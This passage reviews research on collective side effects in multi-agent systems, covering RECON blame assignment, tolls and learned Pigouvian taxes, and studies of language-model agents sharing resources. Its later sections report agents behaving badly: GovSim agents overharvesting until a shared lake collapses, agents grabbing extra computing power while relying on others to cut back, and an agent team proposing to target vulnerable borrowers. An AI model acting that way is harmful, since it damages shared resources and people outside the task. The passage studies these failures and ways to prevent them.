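In one set of tests, between 10% and 100% of the robots in each team of 25 replanned, starting with those that had the most blame. RECON and its generalised versions reduced the penalty without needing most of the team to replan. In some cases, harm remained even when all 25 replanned. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call this "a problem characteristic and not a limitation of RECON", because a robot that puts its task first may have no harmless way to do it. That is a fair point, but RECON's blame values also go out of date when the robots change course,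 and these tests do not show how much of the remaining harm came from that.

In tests with different team sizes, the researchers had only half of the robots replan because they considered it impractical to change every robot in a large system. RECON and both generalised versions led to lower penalties than the other methods in all three jobs. The generalised version did well even without counterfactual data, which are examples of how the blame would change if a robot carried something else.

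The table shows how many minutes each method took to find plans for 100 robots.

| Method | Underwater | Kitchen | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate agent | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 |
| Generalised RECON, no counterfactual data | 5.5 | 254.4 | 16.1 |
| Generalised RECON, with counterfactual data | 5.7 | 288.0 | 19.0 |

Computing time depended far more on the job than on the method. In the kitchen, RECON took almost three and a half hours, and even the fastest method took two. The robots start work only after this computation is done, so a few hours may be acceptable. A method that planned for every combination of 100 robots' actions could not have run, but the time here grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, which supports the claim that RECON can handle large teams.

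Rustagi and Saisubramanian left coordinated learning out of these tests because they considered it too slow for large problems. Nobody seems to have compared it with their method on the same task, so there is no direct evidence about which removes more harm or how large a team coordinated learning could handle. The tests also omitted the Shapley value and D++, two of the main alternatives for dividing a penalty.

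### A trial with two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also had two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, carry out the underwater job on a laboratory floor. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table gives the percentage of side-effect states that the robots encountered.

| Method | Side-effect states | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40.3% | 5.4 |
| Difference reward | 38.9% | 6.7 |
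| Considerate agent | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| Generalised RECON, with counterfactual data | 10.3% | 5.3 |

Generalised RECON cut the rate by about three quarters, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. The other two methods had little effect or made things worse.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the considerate agent's poor result to the size of the team. With only two robots, the joint penalty is small, so each robot takes less care to avoid side effects. This could explain why the method works less well with two robots than with 25, but not why it did worse than no treatment, because untreated robots take no care at all. The gap between the method and no treatment is 6.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the standard deviations, so part of it may be chance.

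The adaptation may also have affected the result. Alamdari and colleagues designed their agent to protect the interests of others who act after it has finished. In this trial, both robots act at the same time and the harm is to coral, so the trial is weak evidence about how the considerate agent performs in the setting it was designed for.

The difference reward had a similar disadvantage. The adapted version calculates a robot's individual penalty by taking the actual joint penalty and subtracting the highest joint penalty the robot could have caused by carrying something else. Suppose both robots are carrying sample A, samples A and B are equally harmful, and the penalty is $\ln(N+1)$ for $N$ robots with the same sample. The actual penalty is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If one robot had carried sample B instead, the total would have been $2\ln 2 = 1.39$. The robot's individual penalty is therefore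 $1.10 - 1.39 = -0.29$, so it receives a small bonus for passing close to the coral with sample A. The usual difference reward, which removes the robot from the comparison, would give it a penalty of $1.10 - 0.69 = 0.41$. That version might have done considerably better than 38.9%.

### Did the harm need several robots?

RECON's simulations all used a penalty of this logarithmic kind. In full, it is

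$$R_N(s) = \sum_{d} \sum_{k} \beta_k \log(\alpha_d N_k + 1)$$

where $d$ is a harm-related feature, such as the type of sample, and $N_k$ is the number of robots for which that feature has the value $k$. The weight $\beta_k$ sets how harmful that value is, and $\alpha_d$ sets how sensitive the penalty is to the number of robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithm to represent harm that levels off as more robots become involved.

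With $\alpha_d = 1$ and $\beta_k = 1$, the first robot adds 0.69 to the penalty, but the eleventh adds only 0.09. The penalty for one robot near the coral is 63% of the penalty for two.

A robot could reduce the penalty by keeping its sample away from the coral, whatever the others did, so the simulations are weaker evidence about collective harm. A penalty designed for one robot might have taught it the same thing. To find out, the experimenters would have needed to compare these robots with ones that each learned to avoid harmful situations by themselves, and to use a joint penalty that stayed at zero until a second robot arrived.

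The logarithm also suits RECON's way of assigning blame, because a robot adding to the harm can always lower the penalty slightly on its own. None of RECON's published tests includes a threshold like the one in the corridor example, where RECON blames the uninvolved fifth robot as much as the other four.

The trial with real robots has the same weakness, according to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, where the penalty applies when "either or both robots carrying boxes" cross a marked spot. The page describes the trial as a warehouse job, but the paper describes it as the underwater one, so the two accounts may not cover exactly the same runs. If one robot was enough to trigger the penalty, most of the recorded harm may have involved only one. For example, if each robot were on a marked spot 23% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would be on a marked spot about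 41% of the time, but both would be only 5% of the time.

The box-pushing and painting tests are better evidence on this point, because their penalties require two robots. But they are also simplified, because their interaction graphs were all trees, the easiest case for the message-passing algorithm.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers also wrote the penalties themselves. That let them measure exactly how much harm remained, but it meant they knew from the start what the harm was. Neither paper tests whether its method would lead designers to notice a side effect they had not thought of.

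### Work since 2024

No independent replication or larger test of either method seems to have appeared by December 2026. Choudhury and colleagues planned to extend their work to side effects among changing groups of agents, but Choudhury's publication list has no later paper on side effects in teams. In *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a summary of doctoral research, Rustagi (2025) named two other directions: teams that see only part of their surroundings, and surroundings that change over time.

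In the closest later work from the same group, *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026), five mobile robots carried out a version of the underwater job. The robots did not know at the start which objective had priority, so they travelled to places where they could find out together, and then planned routes that avoided collisions. This was a larger physical team than the pair of TurtleBots, but the study did not test RECON or measure collective side effects.

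Other researchers have tried penalties on different kinds of teams. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a method that scales each agent's penalty by a score for its responsibility, and reports a consistently better balance between harm and the group's overall welfare.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers then tried automatic checks that report errors caused by earlier edits, and one version identified the exact code responsible. With this feedback, the agents seemed able to keep granting favours while finding safer ways to carry them out.

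## What if the agents serve different interests?

All the methods so far assume that someone can give every agent its share of a common penalty. Nobody can do that when four companies each send a robot into the same corridor. Each company trains its robot to save its own time and has little reason to penalise the robot for delaying a rival's robot or a passing worker.

Such a delay is an externality, because the company does not count the cost to others. The usual remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, which equals the cost each party imposes on others. A company that pays this tax will try to avoid the harm even if it cares only about its own costs. The difference reward resembles a Pigouvian tax because it penalises an agent for the loss it causes the group, but it is only a number in a training program.

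### A toll on the corridor

Suppose ten agents, each with a different owner, have to cross a building. They can use a corridor, which takes as many minutes as it has users, or a detour, which always takes 10 minutes. The corridor is never slower than the detour, and it is faster whenever at least one other agent takes the detour. Self-interested agents therefore all use the corridor, where each spends 10 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes.

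If $k$ agents use the corridor, the total is

$$k^2 + 10\,(10-k)$$

because $k$ agents spend $k$ minutes each and the others spend 10. The total is lowest at $k=5$. The figures in this example, like the later ones for three robots and a blocked worker, are new calculations.

| Agents in the corridor | Minutes for each of them | Delay each one causes the others | Total for all ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
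| 10 | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 84 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 76 |

The third column shows the externality. When six agents are in the corridor, one that switched to the detour would lose 4 minutes and save the other five a minute each. The group would gain a minute overall, but the agent stays in the corridor because switching would make it worse off.

If the building's owner charges a toll worth 5 minutes, five agents in the corridor each spend 5 minutes and pay 5. This equals the 10 minutes of the detour, so none gains by leaving. A sixth agent would spend 6 minutes and pay 5, so none gains by entering. The Pigouvian tax is 4, the delay in minutes that each of the five causes the others, and it also keeps five agents stable. However, a toll of 5 could also leave four agents in the corridor, because a fifth would gain nothing by entering, and a toll of 4 could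 leave six, because none would gain by leaving. With any toll strictly between 4 and 5, five is the only stable number.

The agents gain nothing from the toll of 5 unless they get the money back. Five of them spend 10 minutes on the detour, and the other five each spend 5 minutes in the corridor and pay a toll of 5, so everyone is as badly off as when the corridor was crowded. The whole gain of 25 minutes goes to the owner of the building. If the owner divides the revenue equally among the ten agents, each agent's cost falls to 7.5.

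### How a toll differs from a trained penalty

A penalty in training changes what an agent tries to achieve. It works even where nobody monitors the agent, but only the agent's developer can add it. A toll charges for an action without changing the agent's objective, so it can influence agents that the toll-setter did not build. The toll-setter must be able to see who enters and collect payment, and the agent or its owner must respond to the price.

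Companies could agree to install penalties voluntarily, but each would then face the original problem. With six agents in the corridor, a company that trains its agent to go around makes its own deliveries 4 minutes slower, and its competitors get the 5 minutes saved.

To choose the right toll, the building's owner has to know how the delay grows with the number of users, how long the detour takes, and how much money a minute is worth to the agents, but not any agent's policy. A company whose robot has an urgent package will be more willing to pay, so the toll, unlike an equal penalty, also helps decide which robots should give way. But a rich company may also pay the toll for a trivial errand.

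An inexact toll can still be useful. A toll of 2 leaves seven or eight agents in the corridor, for a total of 79 or 84 minutes. A toll of 8 leaves one or two, for a total of 91 or 84. Above 9, the toll empties the corridor and the total returns to 100.

So far, the agents have delayed only one another. They can also delay a worker waiting at the end of the corridor. The worker pays no toll and sends no robot, so none of the robots' owners count the worker's lost time. The toll-setter has to estimate the cost of that time and add it to the toll.

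### When the harm comes all at once

Tolls work less well when harm has a threshold. Suppose three robots with different owners carry large shelves, any two shelves in the corridor block the worker, and a blockage does 10 points of harm. Each robot loses 4 points by going around. The total loss is smallest, at 8 points, when one robot uses the corridor and the other two go around.

When all three robots are in the corridor, a tax on the harm each one adds is zero, as is the difference reward. With a flat toll below 4 points, a robot loses less by staying in the corridor than by taking the detour, so all three stay. Above 4 points, all three take the detour and together lose 12 points to prevent 10 points of harm. With ten agents, the flat toll produced a good split because the corridor got faster as agents left, which gave the rest a reason to stay. Here, a robot's trip takes just as long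 whether or not the worker is stuck.

The building's owner could instead sell a single permit to be in the corridor with a large shelf. This limits the number of robots directly, and the company that values the corridor most will buy the permit. But the owner has to know that two shelves are enough to cause the harm.

### Agents that learn to pay one another

Researchers have tried having agents learn a toll instead of calculating it. Their test cases are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone is selfish. In the simplest, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

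*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) adds a planning agent that gives the players extra rewards and punishments. The players learned to cooperate only when the planner was present. Once a player cooperated with high probability, punishing defection took less intervention than rewarding cooperation, so the planner stopped giving rewards. In tests on three games, whether cooperation lasted after the planner was switched off depended on the game, so some groups may need these incentives only while they are learning, but others need them permanently.

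Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave the agents themselves the power to pay. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that observes what the others do and pays each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent improves its policy, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
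3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own earnings from the game in the second episode, minus the cost of the payments it made in the first.

The incentive function is separate because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over many episodes. An ordinary learner that treats paying as one more action incurs the cost immediately and may never learn that the payment produced the later benefit.

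In one test, called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents when two must pull the lever. Agents with incentive functions came close to both totals over 20 runs. Ordinary learners stayed where they were or all went to the door, and ended with negative totals. Learners that could give rewards to others through an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

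In another test, Cleanup, agents earn points by picking apples, which stop growing if too much waste collects in a river. Cleaning the river earns no points. With two agents, one learned to clean while the other picked almost all the apples and gave points to the cleaner. Together they earned almost as many points as a team trained centrally to maximise its joint reward.

An agent can also use payments to exploit another. Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could pay with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first agent paid the second to cooperate while defecting itself. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both agents could pay and learned to cooperate. Recipients could not refuse a payment. The paper leaves open how to stop agents from misusing incentives.

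Payments between agents also help only those who can pay. In Cleanup, the agent that wants apples can pay for a clean river, but the worker in the corridor is not one of the learners and has nothing to offer the robots.

### A learned Pigouvian tax

A central tax-setter can represent people who cannot pay, at least in principle. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, short for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, trained one for groups of self-interested agents. They define an agent's externality as the loss of total welfare $W$ caused by its action $a_i$ when all the others act as they would in the best joint plan $a^*$:

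$$E_i = W(a^*) - W(a^*_{-i}, a_i)$$

This differs from the difference reward, which takes the others' actual behaviour as given, and the change matters for collective harm. When all three robots are in the corridor, the difference reward penalises none of them. With the worker's 10 points counted as part of the welfare, the best plan loses 8 points. If one robot that should have gone around enters the corridor instead, the blockage does 10 points of harm and the remaining detour loses 4, for a total of 14. That robot therefore has an externality of 6, as does the other robot that should have gone around. The robot assigned to the corridor has an externality of zero.

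The definition has drawbacks, too. If the robots are identical, the choice of which one gets the corridor is arbitrary, yet only that robot is not taxed. Calculating the tax also requires first finding the best joint plan, which is the hard part of the original problem. The published formula also appears to have a sign error. It adds $E_i$ to the agent's reward, so the agent would gain by doing harm, whereas a tax has to subtract it.

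Hua and colleagues train a tax planner rather than calculating $E_i$ directly. The planner takes the whole state and every agent's actions as input. It sets each agent's tax rate, as a percentage of that agent's reward, and the share of the revenue each agent gets back as an allowance. The planner's own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. An extra training term keeps taxes and allowances roughly in balance, so the planner cannot create rewards by handing out more than it collects.

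In Escape Room, the planner taxed the agent that left through the door and paid those that pulled the lever. The agents learned to finish in a single step, the fastest possible. Hua and colleagues also tested the agents that pay one another, which came close to the best total but were less stable. In a version of Cleanup with five agents on a larger map, the agents divided the work. In one episode, one agent only cleaned, two split their time between cleaning and picking apples, and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the two full-time pickers heavily and gave the full-time cleaner a large allowance.

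These results are encouraging, but they come from two small games, and the theory behind them does not cover collective harm. The proof that the learned tax approximates the ideal one leaves out the agents' influence on one another, which is the source of the harm in a blocked corridor. A percentage tax also takes nothing from an agent that earns nothing, so a robot could block the corridor without penalty until it delivered its shelf.

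Like the agents, the planner has no incentive to protect outsiders, because its reward includes only the agents' rewards. To protect the worker, the designers would have to include the worker's losses in the planner's reward, which requires already knowing about the harm. They would also have to decide who controls the planner. If it maximised its own revenue instead of the agents' total reward, taxation could become another way to exploit the agents.

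### Language models that share a lake

Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether agents built on language models can share a resource without anyone taxing them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used test, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see and discuss what everyone caught. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If it falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

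The five agents can each catch 10 tons per month indefinitely from a full lake. One agent can safely catch 20 tons if the others catch little, because the remaining 80 tons recover to 100 within the month. If all five catch 20 tons, they empty the lake. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds sharing a pasture and one with factories polluting a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each language model five times in each of the three versions. The table gives the averages for the 13 models in their main results. An agent that always took its sustainable share would harvest 120 units in the year.

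| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Several of the weakest models used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. One agent could do this alone, since the rules allow it to ask for everything. But for two of these models, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, the agents' harvests were nearly equal, which suggests that they caused the collapse together. The harvests of Llama-3-8B agents were much less equal, so a few agents may have done most of the damage.

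The agents seem to have failed partly because they did not work out the consequences of the group's behaviour. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource then survived four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units. The researchers call this universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the test does not separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of the number.

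Conversation helped as well. Among the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs, removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by 22%. The agents had mostly used these discussions to agree on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

These agreements sometimes broke down when an agent arrived that had not agreed to them. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable harvest before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer harvested a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to take less, even though they could not fine it.

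### Do more capable models do better?

In GovSim, the larger models clearly did better than the smaller ones, but all the models tested are now old. The test is still used, for example in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies it to groups of three and five agents with models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. These models are also far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

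A different test produced the opposite pattern. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. The agents knew the capacity and the group size but could not communicate. In 43 runs, groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models.

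The harm is collective because one request alone never exceeds the capacity. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning tend to make the same choice at the same time. Their comparison of model sizes did not fully control for other differences between the runs, so it is only weak evidence that capability itself makes the problem worse.

They compare the models with agents that each request a unit at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would cause an overload in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31.25% with four agents and two units. This is a demanding standard, because behaving that way is not in an agent's own interest. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is one. Otherwise it loses a point. If three agents each request the single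 unit a third of the time, requesting scores a point with probability 4/9 and holding back with probability only 1/9, so a self-interested agent would request more often.

If all three agents follow the same random strategy and none can gain by changing it, each requests the unit half the time and the overload rate is 50%. With four agents and two units, the rate is about 57%. By this new calculation, the smaller models did about as well as would be expected of self-interested agents, and only the larger models did clearly worse. The rest of the gap comes from the scoring, which rewards an agent for guessing correctly and does not penalise it for the overload.

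Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven very small language models that predicted demand from recent rounds. Groups that combined different models with learning caused more overloads than simple random agents when the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, and fewer when it was greater. With a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet some agents scored a point in 84.2% of rounds. Most of those points must have come from holding back during an overload, so a high score did not mean the agent had used the resource. These models only forecast digits and do not reason about the group, so the result is weak evidence about current language models.

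### A race for computing power

A 2026 study looked at agents that have an incentive to ask for too much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a server shared by five agents that generate images, text, video, code and speech. It can supply 20 TFLOPS, a measure of computing speed, and each agent may request between 2 and 8. If the total request $X$ exceeds 20, the server reduces every agent's allocation to

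$$\text{request} \times \left(\frac{20}{X}\right)^2$$

If all five request 4, each gets 4, but if all five request 8, each gets 2 and half the server's capacity is wasted.

No agent can cause this harm alone. If one requests 8 and the others each request the minimum of 2, the total is 16 and the server meets every request. But if the others each request 4, an agent that raises its own request from 4 to 8 brings the total to 24. Its allocation rises from 4 to about 5.6, while each of the others falls from 4 to about 2.8. Under this formula, an agent gets more computing power by requesting more, whatever the others do, so purely self-interested agents would all request 8 and each receive 2.

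Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The first told the agents to put their own task quality ahead of avoiding an overload, the second reversed that order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third led to less waste than the first, but none eliminated it, even though the agents received a report after every round on how much the server had reduced their allocations. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back.

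Each condition lasted only five rounds, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. The most informative result comes from the agents told to make avoiding overloads their first priority, because self-interest does not explain it as easily. Those agents had the right priority but still needed to agree on how much each would request.

The researchers conclude that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits, since instructions were not enough. A toll is another option, which they did not test. When all five agents request 4 units, an agent that requests one more gains less than 0.6 of a unit, and one that requests one fewer loses a full unit. If an agent's benefit is proportional to its computing power, any toll worth between 0.6 and 1 unit per unit requested would therefore keep all five at 4. This is a new calculation, and it assumes that the agents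 respond to prices as self-interested agents would.

### Harm to people outside the group

In all of these simulations, the agents harm themselves. They run out of fish or computing power, so they have some reason to stop. In Anthropic's 2026 study *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues examined harm to outsiders by giving 12 business and software tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that share a goal. The teams consistently scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. When a bank asked for more profitable loans, for example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers, but a team using the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, proposed targeting them.

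One reason was that agents with narrow roles completed their own parts without considering the whole. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks, so it depends on the model and isn't inevitable when agents work in teams.

Penalties and information can both reduce harm to people who take no part in the agents' dealings. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026), feedback identifying the change that caused the harm cut the harmful share of assistance between agents from 43.9% to 20.7%. A penalty for harm to an absent third party cut it to 24.1%.
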